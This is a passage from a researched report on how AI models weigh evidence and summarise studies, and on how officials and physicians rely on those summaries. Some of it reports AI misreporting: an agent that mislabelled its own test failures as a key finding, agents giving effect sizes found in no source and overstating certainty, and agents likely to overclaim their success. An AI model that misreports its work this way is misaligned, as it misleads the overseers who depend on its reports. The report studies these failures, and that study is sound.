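| 0.3 | 1.70 reports | 89.2% | 77.5% | 97.6% |
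| 0.6 | 1.27 reports | 82.9% | 77.5% | 97.6% |
| 1 | 1 report | 77.5% | 77.5% | 97.6% |

Clemen and Winkler's formula would give 1.88 and 1.36 for the two middle rows. It is slightly off because it assumes errors follow a bell curve, but these reports are either right or wrong.

Without special instructions, all but three of the 5,952 answers from Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were within 0.1 percentage points of the correct probability. Shao and colleagues then told the models to use only the earliest report from each source, and both did. When the reports erred independently, the models therefore discarded four of six good pieces of evidence, and their typical error (the root mean square) rose from almost nothing to 21 percentage points. When the reports always agreed, the instruction didn't affect accuracy because the models had already been right.

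GPT-6 Luna, which ran without reasoning, started out much less accurate. In more than half of its answers, it repeated the starting probability. With independent reports, the instruction reduced its typical error from 28 points to 25, even though Luna gave the rule's answer in only one of the 415 cases where that answer differed from the starting probability. The error seems to have fallen instead because the instruction made Luna respond to the evidence a little more often, and even a crude response was more accurate than none.

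Claude Haiku 5.5 had the problem the instruction is meant to solve. It counted three reports that were certain to agree as if they were 2.9 independent ones. The instruction reduced its typical error from 18 points to 3 in that case, but raised it from 12 points to 21 when the reports were independent. Whether the instruction helps depends on how dependent the reports are and how the model weighs them without it, neither of which can be inferred from whether the model follows the instruction.

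A gentler instruction avoided most of the harm. Models were told that copies and rewordings add nothing, but that other reports from the same source may add something and should not be counted too much or too little. With this instruction, Opus and Sol were almost exactly right at every level of dependence. It helped Haiku much less than the strict rule did when the reports always agreed, so no single instruction was best for every model.

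Shao and colleagues report that Gao, Li and colleagues found a milder form of the same side effect in *Copies or Sources?* (2026), which tested how models count restated evidence when several AI agents share information. Statements about where documents came from sometimes reduced the influence of documents that were not copies, by 0.04 to 0.12 in log odds. For a model starting at a probability of 50%, that is a shift of at most 3 percentage points, far less than the damage from telling Opus to ignore most of the reports.

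An official rarely knows the correlation between two sources' errors. Shao and colleagues reran part of their test with only a verbal description of how dependent the reports were. Opus and Sol matched the exact answer in 32% and 44% of cases, down from 100% when they had the numbers. A perfect score was no longer possible because the prompt left out information needed for the exact answer, but Opus's estimates were still sensible. At a dependence of 0.3, it treated three agreeing reports as worth 1.86 independent ones, when the correct figure was 1.70.

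## Study quality in medical reviews

Medical reviewers also have to allow for flaws whose effect on the results nobody has measured. A trial report may state that a fifth of the patients dropped out, but nobody knows how those patients fared or how far their absence shifted the result. Reviewers therefore grade such flaws in words rather than numbers.

### Risk of bias and certainty of evidence

Reviewers start by assessing the risk of bias in each trial. Cochrane's current tool for randomised trials, RoB 2, covers five sources of bias: a faulty method of assigning people to groups, departures from the planned treatment, missing outcome data, poor measurement of the outcome, and selective reporting of results. Reviewers rate the risk from each as low, high or in between.

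Reviewers then judge the evidence on each outcome as a whole, usually with a system called GRADE. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high certainty. Reviewers lower it to moderate, low or very low if the trials have a high risk of bias, give inconsistent results, bear only indirectly on the question or give an imprecise estimate, or if unfavourable results seem to have gone unpublished. Imprecision is only one of these five reasons, so a precise estimate can still get a low grade.

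*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) reproduces results from a Cochrane review of cholera vaccines in which the larger body of evidence got the lower grade. Two trials with 168,540 participants found that the vaccine Shanchol reduced cases by 64% over two years, and the reviewers rated this evidence as moderate certainty. A single trial with 54,519 participants found an 80% reduction over five years, which the reviewers rated as high certainty.

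One two-year trial found a reduction of 76% and the other found 45%. On the logarithmic scale that reviewers use for ratios of risks, their standard errors were 0.11 and 0.15, so weighting by precision alone would give them 65% and 35% of the pooling weight. The reviewers estimated the variance between trials (τ²) at 0.33. Adding this to each trial's own variance makes the weights almost equal, at 51% and 49%, and widens the 95% interval for the reduction from 62–73% to 19–84%. The difference between the two results is probably why the evidence did not get the top grade.

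### How a large study can be precise and wrong

Reviewers using GRADE assess bias separately because the standard error doesn't include it. Suppose the official with three studies of job training finds a fourth, which compares 20,000 people who signed up for the programme with 20,000 who did not. The estimated gain is 12 points, with a standard error of 0.5. Suppose also that the true effect is only 3 points, and the other 9 arise because the people who signed up were more motivated.

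The new study has a precision of 4, and the three earlier studies have a combined precision of 0.51. Precision weighting therefore gives the new study 89% of the weight and raises the pooled estimate from 3.3 to 11.0 points, with a 95% interval from 10.1 to 11.9. This estimate is nearly four times too large, but the narrow interval would make the official almost certain of it.

If b is the bias, a study's expected squared error is SE² + b². Here that is 0.25 + 81 = 81.25, and recruiting ten times as many people would reduce it only to 81.03. If the official knew that biases in such studies were typically about 9 points and equally likely to be positive or negative, the correct weight would be 1/(SE² + b²), or 0.012. The study of 40,000 people would then get about as much weight as the pilot of 100, and the pooled estimate would be 3.5.

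Reviewers almost never know how large a study's bias is. They usually leave badly biased studies out of the main analysis, or calculate the result with and without them, and rate the remaining evidence as less certain. A model that summarises medical research has to make similar judgements, usually without anyone telling it which studies are flawed.

### MedEvidence

Polzak and colleagues tested whether models reach the same conclusions as Cochrane's reviewers when given the same studies. Their benchmark, MedEvidence, has 284 questions based on 100 Cochrane reviews. Each question asks how two treatments compare on some outcome. A model reads the studies behind the reviewers' conclusion, writes a rationale and picks one of five answers: higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect or insufficient data. "Insufficient data" means the reviewers had no usable data to analyse, and "uncertain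 effect" means they had some but could not draw a firm conclusion.

Of the 24 models tested, DeepSeek V3, an open model, did best with 62.4% correct, followed by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with 60.4%. Their 95% intervals overlap almost completely, so either could be the better model. There were 53 questions that no model answered correctly. Models trained to reason before answering were not consistently better, and neither were models trained on medical text. Reasoning did remove most of the error in Li and colleagues' coin experiments, where the models only had to add up counts.

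Every model did poorly when the right answer was "uncertain effect". The better models rarely gave that answer and often confused it with "no difference". A model that confuses them is ignoring precision, because an interval from a 2% reduction to a 3% increase is good evidence that a treatment changes little, whereas an interval from a 50% reduction to a 100% increase leaves its effect almost entirely unknown.

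The answer key has some of the same confusion, though. Annotators recorded "no difference" whenever the reviewers wrote "no difference" or "no significant difference", and reviewers have often used the second phrase for results with wide intervals too. The annotators also discarded conclusions in which reviewers reported a difference but were very uncertain about it, so the test lacks some of the cases in which a model would be most likely to rely on a striking but weakly supported result.

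Polzak and colleagues also calculated the share of studies behind each question that, read alone, agreed with the reviewers' answer. DeepSeek V3 was right 92.5% of the time when all the studies agreed with that answer, and 41.2% when none did. The researchers conclude that models, unlike human experts, struggle to judge the quality of evidence and are not sceptical enough of weak findings.

### Whether the models lack scepticism

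The drop from 92.5% to 41.2% is weak support for that conclusion, because questions on which no single study gives the right answer are harder for anyone. For example, if four equally precise trials each find a benefit 1.2 standard errors from zero, each alone would count as "no difference", but together they put the benefit 2.4 standard errors from zero, so the right answer is that the treatment works. A model that gets this wrong has failed to combine the trials, and more scepticism would make its performance worse. No human readers took the test, so the models' scores can't be compared with people's.

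The measure of agreement is also partly circular, because DeepSeek V3 produced it. Polzak and colleagues gave that model one study at a time and counted a study as agreeing with the reviewers if the model's answer matched theirs. When a question had only one study, DeepSeek V3 therefore did nearly the same task twice, and the question went into the no-agreement group if the model got it wrong the first time. This would create a gap between the groups whether or not the model was sceptical. When a question had several studies and none agreed, a correct answer may even be a sign that the model combined them well.

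Scores also fell with the reviewers' GRADE certainty ratings, which they assigned without any model. But the answers "uncertain effect" and "insufficient data" were concentrated among the questions with the least certain evidence, so much of this decline could come from the models' reluctance to answer "uncertain effect". That reluctance is better evidence of overconfidence than the agreement figures.

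Some transcripts show the opposite error. The two studies for a question about fluid-filled cysts after surgery seemed to conflict, and DeepSeek V3 answered "uncertain effect", but the reviewers had pooled the studies and found no significant difference. DeepSeek V3 gave the same answer to a question about preventing strokes, where one of three trials had found a benefit in a secondary analysis. Most of the other models correctly answered "no difference".

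The models also had less information than the reviewers. Full text was available for only 114 of the 329 studies. For the rest, the models had just the abstract, which seldom gives enough detail to judge how investigators assigned patients or handled missing data. No model reached 60% even on questions with a single study, which don't require weighing studies against each other, so the overall scores can't measure weighting alone.

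In a second version of the test, each model was prompted to act as a Cochrane reviewer, note each study's design and size, and grade it using a table that ran from meta-analyses of trials down to expert opinion. Accuracy still depended on the certainty of the evidence. The five weakest models improved, but several of the best got worse, and DeepSeek V3's score fell by nearly 20%. The grades may have been too coarse to help, since the table had only two levels for individual trials. The models also had to answer from their own summaries of the studies, so they could no longer use numbers the summaries left out.

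Polzak and colleagues did not vary a trial's sample size or methods while keeping its result the same. A direct test of scepticism would do so, for example by giving a model two versions of a report that differ only in whether 2% or 40% of patients dropped out.

Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, took 203 of the MedEvidence questions and replaced the treatment, in both the question and the studies, with an invented word, an unrelated medicine, an everyday object or a poison. Nine models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly drew the same conclusions as they had for the original treatments. Asking the models to be sceptical led to more "uncertain" answers, but no model gave that answer much more often for the altered treatments than for the original ones. Asking them to answer as an experienced clinician and Cochrane reviewer made no difference.

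This is clearer evidence of credulity than the original test provided, because a trial in which a bowling ball cures an illness ought to raise doubts. But the questions could begin with "Given these studies", which a model could reasonably take as an instruction to accept them. Mo and colleagues also left out every question with the correct answer "uncertain effect" or "insufficient data". Nobody seems to have published results for the newest frontier models on the original questions, so the 2025 scores are weak evidence about current systems.

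### A question that every model missed

One MedEvidence question shows how several errors can combine. During the Covid pandemic, researchers studied people who had been in contact with a case at school. Some isolated for ten days, while others kept attending and took a test every day. The question was whether daily testing changed the rate of all infections confirmed by laboratory (PCR) tests. The reviewers had one study and answered "uncertain effect", and all 24 models got the question wrong.

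DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference". It cited a rate ratio of 0.96, meaning 4% fewer infections with daily testing, and a 95% interval from 0.75 to 1.22. The standard error on the logarithmic scale is

SE = (ln 1.22 − ln 0.75) / 3.92 = 0.124

The data are therefore compatible with anything from a 25% reduction to a 22% increase. Ruling out changes of more than about 10% in either direction would require a standard error of roughly 0.05, which means about six times the precision.

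DeepSeek V3 also used the wrong outcome, because the ratio of 0.96 covers only infections with symptoms. Its answer is defensible for that outcome, since the study found daily testing was not meaningfully worse by the standard its investigators had set. The reviewers were concerned with all infections, for which the interval was also wide, and many test results for staff were missing. Data were available for 76% of the schools that used isolation and 83% of those that used daily testing. DeepSeek V3 had the full paper but mentioned neither the wide interval nor the missing results.

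On another question, DeepSeek V3 was the only model to get the right answer. A study of 87 infants compared two ways of monitoring feeding and recorded two cases of a serious bowel disease in one group and none in the other. If the groups were about the same size, both cases would fall in the same group half the time by chance alone. DeepSeek V3 noted the small sample and the few cases, and answered "uncertain effect". So it could take sample size into account without being prompted to, but it did not do so reliably.

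### Agents that search for the evidence

Newer benchmarks require models to find the studies as well as combine them. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents questions from recent Cochrane reviews and let them search the web, but blocked the reviews themselves. They split each agent's conclusion into separate facts and gave it a score from 0 to 1 that combined how many of those facts the review supported with how many of the reviewers' own conclusions the agent covered.

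The best of the first eight systems scored 0.337 and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411, while the reviewers' own conclusions scored 0.95. A true statement that does not appear in the review counts against an agent, so the agents' scores may be too low. But Jung and colleagues examined 20 agent logs closely and found that 18 contained errors in combining the evidence. Some agents overstated evidence that the reviewers had called very uncertain, and others gave effect sizes that appeared in none of their sources.

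*EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) tested more directly whether agents convey the certainty of evidence. The benchmark has 65 questions from 50 Cochrane reviews published between July and October 2026. Four open models, all run on one laptop, searched medical databases and reported the effect, its size and its GRADE certainty. Another model marked the answers.

When the agents could find the Cochrane review, their average scores were between 0.84 and 0.90 out of 1. They gave the right GRADE level, or one next to it, in at least 96% of attempts. But they often described the effect in words that did not fit the reviewers' grade.

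| Certainty of evidence | Expected wording | Attempts without suitable wording |
|---|---|---|
| High | A plain statement | 10% |
| Moderate | "Probably" or "likely" | 29% |
| Low | "May" or "might" | 48% |
| Very low | "Very uncertain" | 5% |

In 78% of the answers with unsuitable wording, the wording was too strong. An agent might, for example, correctly report low certainty but then state plainly that a treatment makes little or no difference. Such plain statements of no difference make up nearly half of the overstatements, and Gumus leaves open whether they should count as errors. No physician had checked the marking scheme when the results came out.

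The low error rate for very uncertain evidence seems to conflict with MedEvidence, where uncertainty was the models' weakest point. These agents probably did better because they could usually read the reviewers' conclusion, whereas the MedEvidence models had to reach it themselves. The agents found the review in 83% to 87% of attempts, but on average only about 5% of the studies it cited. Their high scores therefore mostly measure how well they report the reviewers' synthesis.

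When Gumus hid the reviews, the average scores fell to between 0.32 and 0.57. Part of the fall came from agents that kept searching until they ran out of turns, and 43 of 160 attempts ended without an answer. An AI coder classified 17 failed answers and judged that 10 understated the certainty and 2 overstated it. These understatements may not be errors of judgement, because an agent that has seen only a few of the trials has good reason to be less certain than reviewers who pooled them all.

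### Appraising one paper at a time

Models come closer to experts when they appraise a single paper. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), four models and three experts read 24 papers on whether a virus related to a mouse tumour virus causes breast cancer in people. They rated the strength of each paper's evidence from 1 to 5, and most of the models' ratings were within one point of the expert consensus. GPT-5 tended to be slightly stricter than the experts, and the two Gemini 2.5 models slightly more lenient.

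However, the comparison was not very sensitive. The researchers measured the average distance between pairs of the three experts' ratings, then checked whether adding a model's rating increased it. Three of the six resulting pairs still compared experts only with each other, which dilutes any difference. With only 24 papers, finding no clear difference is also weak evidence that none exists.

When asked about a paper's methods and limitations, the models often failed to mention sample size. The experts also found sample size hard to judge, and in six cases they gave three different answers about whether a sample was large enough. The models also missed contradictions within papers. Of 13 that a human reader had found, GPT-5 found one when given the whole papers but 12 when given only the relevant passages.

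Earlier research on risk of bias gave less favourable results. In *Exploring the potential of Claude 2 for risk of bias assessment*, Claude 2 (2023) agreed only slightly to fairly with Cochrane's reviewers, partly because it judged missing data and a lack of blinding differently. *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* reports that models matched Cochrane's overall rating 57.5% of the time when the rating concerned the effect of being assigned a treatment, and 70% when it concerned the effect of actually following it. Human reviewers agree with each other at best about 80% of the time, according to *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias*, so perfect agreement is not a realistic target.

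Newer models still have trouble with checklist items that require judgement. *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors* (2026) tested how well Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT-5.2 applied a reporting checklist to 17 rheumatology papers. Both models agreed fully with the human reviewers on standard formatting. But when judging whether a paper dealt properly with patients who dropped out, Gemini 3 Pro agreed with the senior reviewer less often than expected by chance. The checklists may be part of the problem. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026) points out that reviewers can differ over what counts as "adequate" follow-up.

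Saadat and Fellay (2026), in *Large Language Models for Variant-Centric Functional Evidence Mining*, separate the direction of evidence from its strength. They had two small OpenAI models read laboratory papers on genetic variants and decide whether a variant damages a gene's function. When the better model, o4-mini, gave an answer, it agreed with expert curators on the direction 96% of the time. But the reported figures imply that at least 85% of the correct answers were "damaging", so giving that answer every time would also have scored well.

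When the models graded the strength of the same evidence on a four-level scale, their accuracy was only about 0.35. Saadat and Fellay suggest that strength depends on how well a laboratory test has been validated, which papers may leave implicit or put in a supplement. Both models are now old, and the study did not include newer ones. But it shows that a model can correctly identify what a study found and still misjudge how much the finding should count.

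### From ratings to weights

Rating each paper correctly is not enough to combine them correctly, because some of the properties that matter belong to the whole set. Four small trials may each be correctly rated as imprecise but give a precise estimate when pooled. If all four share the same bias, however, pooling does not remove it. Four excellent trials can also leave the answer uncertain if they disagree, as the two cholera trials did. A model that reads papers one at a time and then averages its judgments would miss the pooled precision, the shared bias and the disagreement.

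Models may also detect a problem but fail to account for it, as happened with impossible statistics for some of Pradhan and Goley's models and with two papers from one trial for GPT-5.5. Longer inputs probably add to the problem. On MedEvidence, all but the largest models were less accurate on the longest sets of studies.

A rating scale also can't represent differences in precision as large as those between real studies. Suppose a model sensibly rates the job-training pilot 2 out of 5 and each large trial 4, then uses the ratings as weights. Its pooled estimate would be (2 × 20 + 4 × 4 + 4 × 2)/10, or 6.4 points, whereas precision weighting gives 3.3. Even the most extreme ratings, 1 for the pilot and 5 for each trial, would give the pilot 9% of the weight instead of 2% and produce an estimate of 4.5.

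## What reaches the human overseer

An error in a pooled estimate does harm only when somebody acts on it. Suppose the ministry funds a training programme only if it raises the share of people in work by more than 5 percentage points. The simple mean of the three studies is 8.7 points, so an official who relies on it will fund the programme. Precision weighting gives 3.3 points, or 4.8 if true effects vary between places with τ = 5, and the official should reject the programme on either estimate.

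The decision depends on how much weight the pilot gets. The two large trials average 3 points and the pilot found 20, so if the pilot's pooling weight is a and the trials share the rest equally, the pooled estimate is

3 × (1 − a) + 20 × a = 3 + 17a

This exceeds 5 when the pilot's weight, a, is more than 2/17, or about 12%. The correct weight is 2% if the effect is the same everywhere and 10% if τ = 5. Using quality ratings of 2, 4 and 4 out of 5 as weights would give the pilot 20%, which is enough for the programme to be funded.

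The two correct estimates lead to the same decision, but with very different confidence. For an official with no prior opinion, an estimate of 3.3 with a standard error of 1.4 leaves about a 12% chance that the true effect is above 5. An estimate of 4.8 with a standard error of 3.6 leaves a 47% chance that the average effect is above 5, so another trial might be worth paying for. If τ were more than about 5.6, the correct estimate would itself be above 5. An official who receives only the advice "do not fund" would not see these probabilities or know that the estimate depends on τ.

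### What the official would need to see

Suppose the chatbot used the simple mean and replies that the programme raises employment by about 9 points. Three large trials that each found 9 points would produce the same reply, so even an official who reads it carefully can't tell that the chatbot weighted the trials equally. Each additional piece of information would allow a different check.

| Added to the summary | What the official can now work out |
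|---|---|
| The three effects (20, 4 and 2) | The answer is their simple mean |
| The sample sizes | The pilot is far smaller and probably has too much weight |
| The standard errors or intervals | The correct estimate if the effect is the same everywhere |
| The value of τ | The correct estimate if effects vary |

Even then, the official also needs to know how each study chose its participants and whether any of the studies share data.

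An interval around the pooled estimate shows the official how uncertain the estimate is, but not whether the weights are right. For the simple mean it runs from 1.9 to 15.5, which correctly shows that the effect could be below 5. The official could suspect the weights only by comparing this interval with the northern trial's, which runs from 0.1 to 7.9. If all three studies measure the same effect, combining them properly can't give a less precise answer than the best of them gives alone, yet the pooled interval is 1.7 times as wide as the northern trial's. This check fails if effects vary between places, because the correct pooled interval can then also be wider than a single trial's.

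### Broader conclusions than the studies reached

Summaries often drop the details that such checks need, and Li and colleagues' coin experiments showed that losing information about the amount of evidence can also distort how a model treats the next result. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) measured a related loss by checking whether the conclusions in 4,900 summaries written by ten models were broader than those in the original texts. Of these summaries, 4,300 were of abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 600 were of full medical articles.

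A summary counted as broadening a finding if it replaced a result about particular patients with a general statement such as "the drug is effective", put a past-tense result in the present tense, or recommended something when the researchers had only described what happened. In one case, the original reported that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them, leaving out the doses, the 26 weeks and the comparison with a placebo.

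The table shows how many summaries of 100 medical abstracts contained at least one such broad conclusion. Only 20 of the original abstracts contained one. The "accuracy" prompt told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 37% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
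| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy made broad conclusions more likely overall, multiplying their odds by 1.90 across the models compared with the plain prompt. The rate rises by a smaller factor than the odds. For ChatGPT-4o, the odds went from 1.9 to 4 while the rate went from 65% to 80%. The 95% interval for the odds ratio is wide, from 1.11 to 3.26, so the true effect could be anything from a slight increase in the odds to roughly a tripling. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell by 7 points, but a change that small in 100 summaries could easily be chance, unlike DeepSeek's 41-point rise.

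Peters and Chin-Yee also compared model summaries of full articles with summaries that medical experts had written for other doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries, while the experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles.

Peters and Chin-Yee use a strict standard that counts changing "did not" to "does not" as broadening, even when the sentence contains "may" or "suggests". Some of the broader statements may well be true. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, so the rates are out of date. Peters and Chin-Yee also didn't count how often a summary left out the sample size or interval, the omission that matters most for weighting. But a general statement such as "the drug is effective" usually gives the reader no number to check.

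### Numbers without their meaning

A summary can also include the numbers without explaining them. California's Racial Justice Act of 2020 lets defendants challenge convictions with statistical evidence of racial disparities, but many of their lawyers have no statistical training. *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (Komarla, 2026) describes a system in which ordinary software calculates the disparities from prison records and GPT-5-mini writes a report on the results. The model receives every estimate, interval, P value and sample size in its prompt. GPT-5-mini and people with university training in statistics scored 30 reports from 0 to 1 on how well the reports explained each element.

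| Element | Human score | GPT-5-mini's score |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of the records | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| P value | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Interval for the odds ratio | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Differences between statistical methods | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Sample size for the odds ratio | 0.61 | 0.49 |

Sample size came last. The reports often gave the number of people in each group without explaining how a small number affects the reliability of the estimate. A lawyer reading one could use those numbers to spot a weak result only if they already knew how to interpret them.

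Part of the low score may come from the marking scheme, which required a split between the two groups no more uneven than 60 to 40. Precision depends on the number of people in each group, so an uneven split can give the more precise comparison. When the two groups' results vary equally, comparing 9,000 people with 1,000 is 3.6 times as precise as comparing 500 with 500. GPT-5-mini also marked its own reports, although it was harsher than the human markers on most elements.

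Komarla points out that the courts haven't settled whether a small disparity measured precisely should count for more than a large one measured noisily. Until they do, a lawyer relying on a report that explains sample size badly could build a case on the equivalent of the pilot.

### Choosing what to put first

Most readers take in only the findings at the top of a summary, so choosing those findings is a kind of weighting. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, tested whether models can do this using its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (November 2026) reported that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which makes it risky to rely on a model to check its own summary.

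Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standard on average. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra had to test other models and set the limit on the length of their answers too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

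Suppose a model would solve 60% of its tasks if given enough space to answer. If a low length limit cuts off 22% of its runs at random, its measured score falls to 47%. With 1,000 runs, the 95% interval is 44% to 50%, so a reader who knows how to use intervals would be confident in a score that is too low. Only someone who looked at the runs or a count of empty answers could find the mistake.

Epoch's tasks come from one organisation, and failing to identify a key finding is a broader fault than overweighting an imprecise one. Still, a model that fails to identify the result that matters might well open its summary of the training programme with the pilot's 20-point result.

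### Whether readers look at the sources

An official could guard against all of this by opening the studies, but few people seem to do so with AI summaries. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) used people's browsing data to study AI Overviews, the summaries that Google puts above many of its search results. People clicked on a source cited in the summary in only about 1% of visits. Many of those searches were probably trivial, and somebody deciding on a budget may be more careful. But even on a search engine for social scientists, the 30 users tested in *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (2026) clicked on slightly fewer results when AI summaries were available. They rarely expanded the summaries, though, so the summaries may have had little to do with the small drop.

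The summaries still influence people. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports an experiment in which 2,004 people saw mock search pages on publicly debated issues, some with an AI summary and some without. Those who saw a summary moved towards its position in their attitudes, intentions and policy support.

People may not notice how much an AI summary influences them. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants said they trusted user reviews more than AI summaries, and often marked the summaries as unhelpful. Yet the summary was the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked it that way. Warning people not to trust AI may therefore do little, because these participants already distrusted it.

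### Good and bad advice in medicine

The best evidence on how professionals use AI advice comes from medicine, and some of it is encouraging. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, a system that searches medical texts and answers questions with citations. They gave 46 physicians 16 questions each about skin disease. The physicians first answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported the answer, and gave a final answer.

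The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with help. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, so the help was useful on average. How they interpreted the citations mattered a great deal.

| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation did |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

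Physicians almost always resisted bad advice when its citations looked irrelevant, but they gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when a citation appeared to support the advice. Unlike the people who used Google, these physicians had to examine every source, so getting readers to look at the sources would not be enough to protect them from bad advice.

The numbers in the bottom row are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not control which citations looked convincing. Physicians judged the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have rated a passage as supportive because the answer had already persuaded them. Part of the overall improvement could also come from having a second try, since the study had no group that reconsidered its answers without help.

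Citations protect even less against bad weighting. The official can use them to confirm that the pilot found 20 points and the large trials found 4 and 2, but a simple mean would still be the wrong way to combine those results.

Randomised trials show that AI can help physicians, though not reliably. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes two trials by Goh and colleagues. Access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, but it did improve their decisions about patient care, though they took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after theirs.

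The harm from wrong advice is also well documented, at least in experiments. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, cite a trial by Qazi and colleagues in which incorrect recommendations from a language model lowered physicians' accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points, even though the physicians had 20 hours of training in using AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment with a larger drop, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. When later ones were wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

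A tool can make physicians less accurate when its advice is wrong and still raise their average accuracy. If a tenth of its advice is wrong and lowers their accuracy by 16 points, correct advice has to raise it by only 1.8 points to make up for the loss. An average improvement is therefore no evidence that physicians catch the tool's mistakes.

Findings from experiments may not hold in practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, compared the notes of specialists who had help from a chatbot with those of specialists who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two apart, and there were no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. The researchers take this as strong evidence that physicians were not simply adopting what the chatbot wrote. But the similarity doesn't show what a physician would have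 done with a wrong report.

### Stating how uncertain the answer is

Overseers might trust weak summaries less if the summaries reported their uncertainty, but the evidence for this is thin. The policymakers in Vivalt and Coville's study responded too little to confidence intervals even without AI, and the people in *First Impressions* were influenced by summaries they already doubted. The paper suggests that confidence scores and AI disclosures may not work on such readers. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study saw citations but no measure of uncertainty, so the results don't show whether reporting uncertainty would help.

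The way a summary displays uncertainty probably affects the conclusions people draw from it. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) recommends gradient plots, in which the colour fades as values become less plausible. The paper cites research in which people drew better-calibrated conclusions from these plots than from bar charts with error bars. The hard edge of an error bar can make values just outside it look impossible, even when values just inside it look possible.

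Researchers could test this with the funding decision by giving officials a summary of the three studies that uses either the simple mean or the precision-weighted mean. Some officials would see only the conclusion, some would see the conclusion with its interval, and a third group would also see each study's effect, interval and weight. If showing the weights helps, the third group should reject the programme whichever estimate the summary gives. If they follow the summary anyway, they had the information they needed but did not use it.

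### Known harms and likely ones

Experiments in medicine have shown directly that bad AI advice makes professionals give worse answers. The advice in those experiments was wrong for reasons other than wrongly weighted evidence, so they don't show that wrong weighting has the same effect. An overweighted small trial could lead a physician to prescribe a treatment that doesn't work, and physicians who defer to a well-cited wrong diagnosis would presumably defer to a well-cited wrong estimate too. This is a reasonable inference from two sets of experiments, but no experiment in either set followed a patient from the wrongly weighted evidence through to treatment.

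The evidence connecting AI summaries to real decisions is less complete for public policy than for medicine. In the experiment with mock search pages, people who saw an AI summary moved towards its position on policy, but they weren't officials and had no budget to spend. An official usually has time to check a summary, and colleagues and a finance department to help, but is less likely than a physician to find out that a decision was wrong.

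A model summarising AI test results for human reviewers often has no standard errors to pass on, because only 16% of more than 400 papers about AI benchmarks report any statistics, according to Arawjo. Many evaluations also use a language model to mark the answers. Researchers commonly check that its marks agree with people's, then run statistical tests on them as if people had given them. In Arawjo's simulations, false positives were most common for many measures of agreement when the agreement was "almost perfect". A likely reason is that when a marker has little random error, even a slight preference for, say, longer answers shows up as a statistically significant difference.

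Epoch's staff caught an error of this kind in the example of the low answer limit. Such an error would do harm if a company's safety team received only the model's conclusion and used it to approve or hold back a system. Models may also be poor judges of their own success. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) had AI agents try to match a training technique that people had invented. The best attempts achieved 15% of its gains, and Owen and Bye warn in the subtitle that AI "will claim otherwise".

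### When human and model errors coincide

A human overseer can catch a model's error only if they don't make the same error. Amoei and colleagues show how to measure this with an invented audit of 1,000 medical cases. Only the physician is wrong in 8.0% of cases, only the model in 6.0%, and both in 1.5%, so the physician is wrong in 9.5% overall and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.095 × 0.075, or 0.71%, of cases. The audit's 1.5% is 2.1 times that, even though the correlation between their errors is only about 0.1.

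Some overlap in errors is normal because some cases are hard for everyone. Knight and Leveson (1986), cited by Amoei and colleagues, ran a million tests on 27 independently written versions of a program and found that the versions failed together far more often than chance would predict. People and models may do somewhat better as a pair. In a comparison on 2,133 medical cases by Zöller and colleagues, physicians' errors differed from models' errors more than different models' errors differed from each other.

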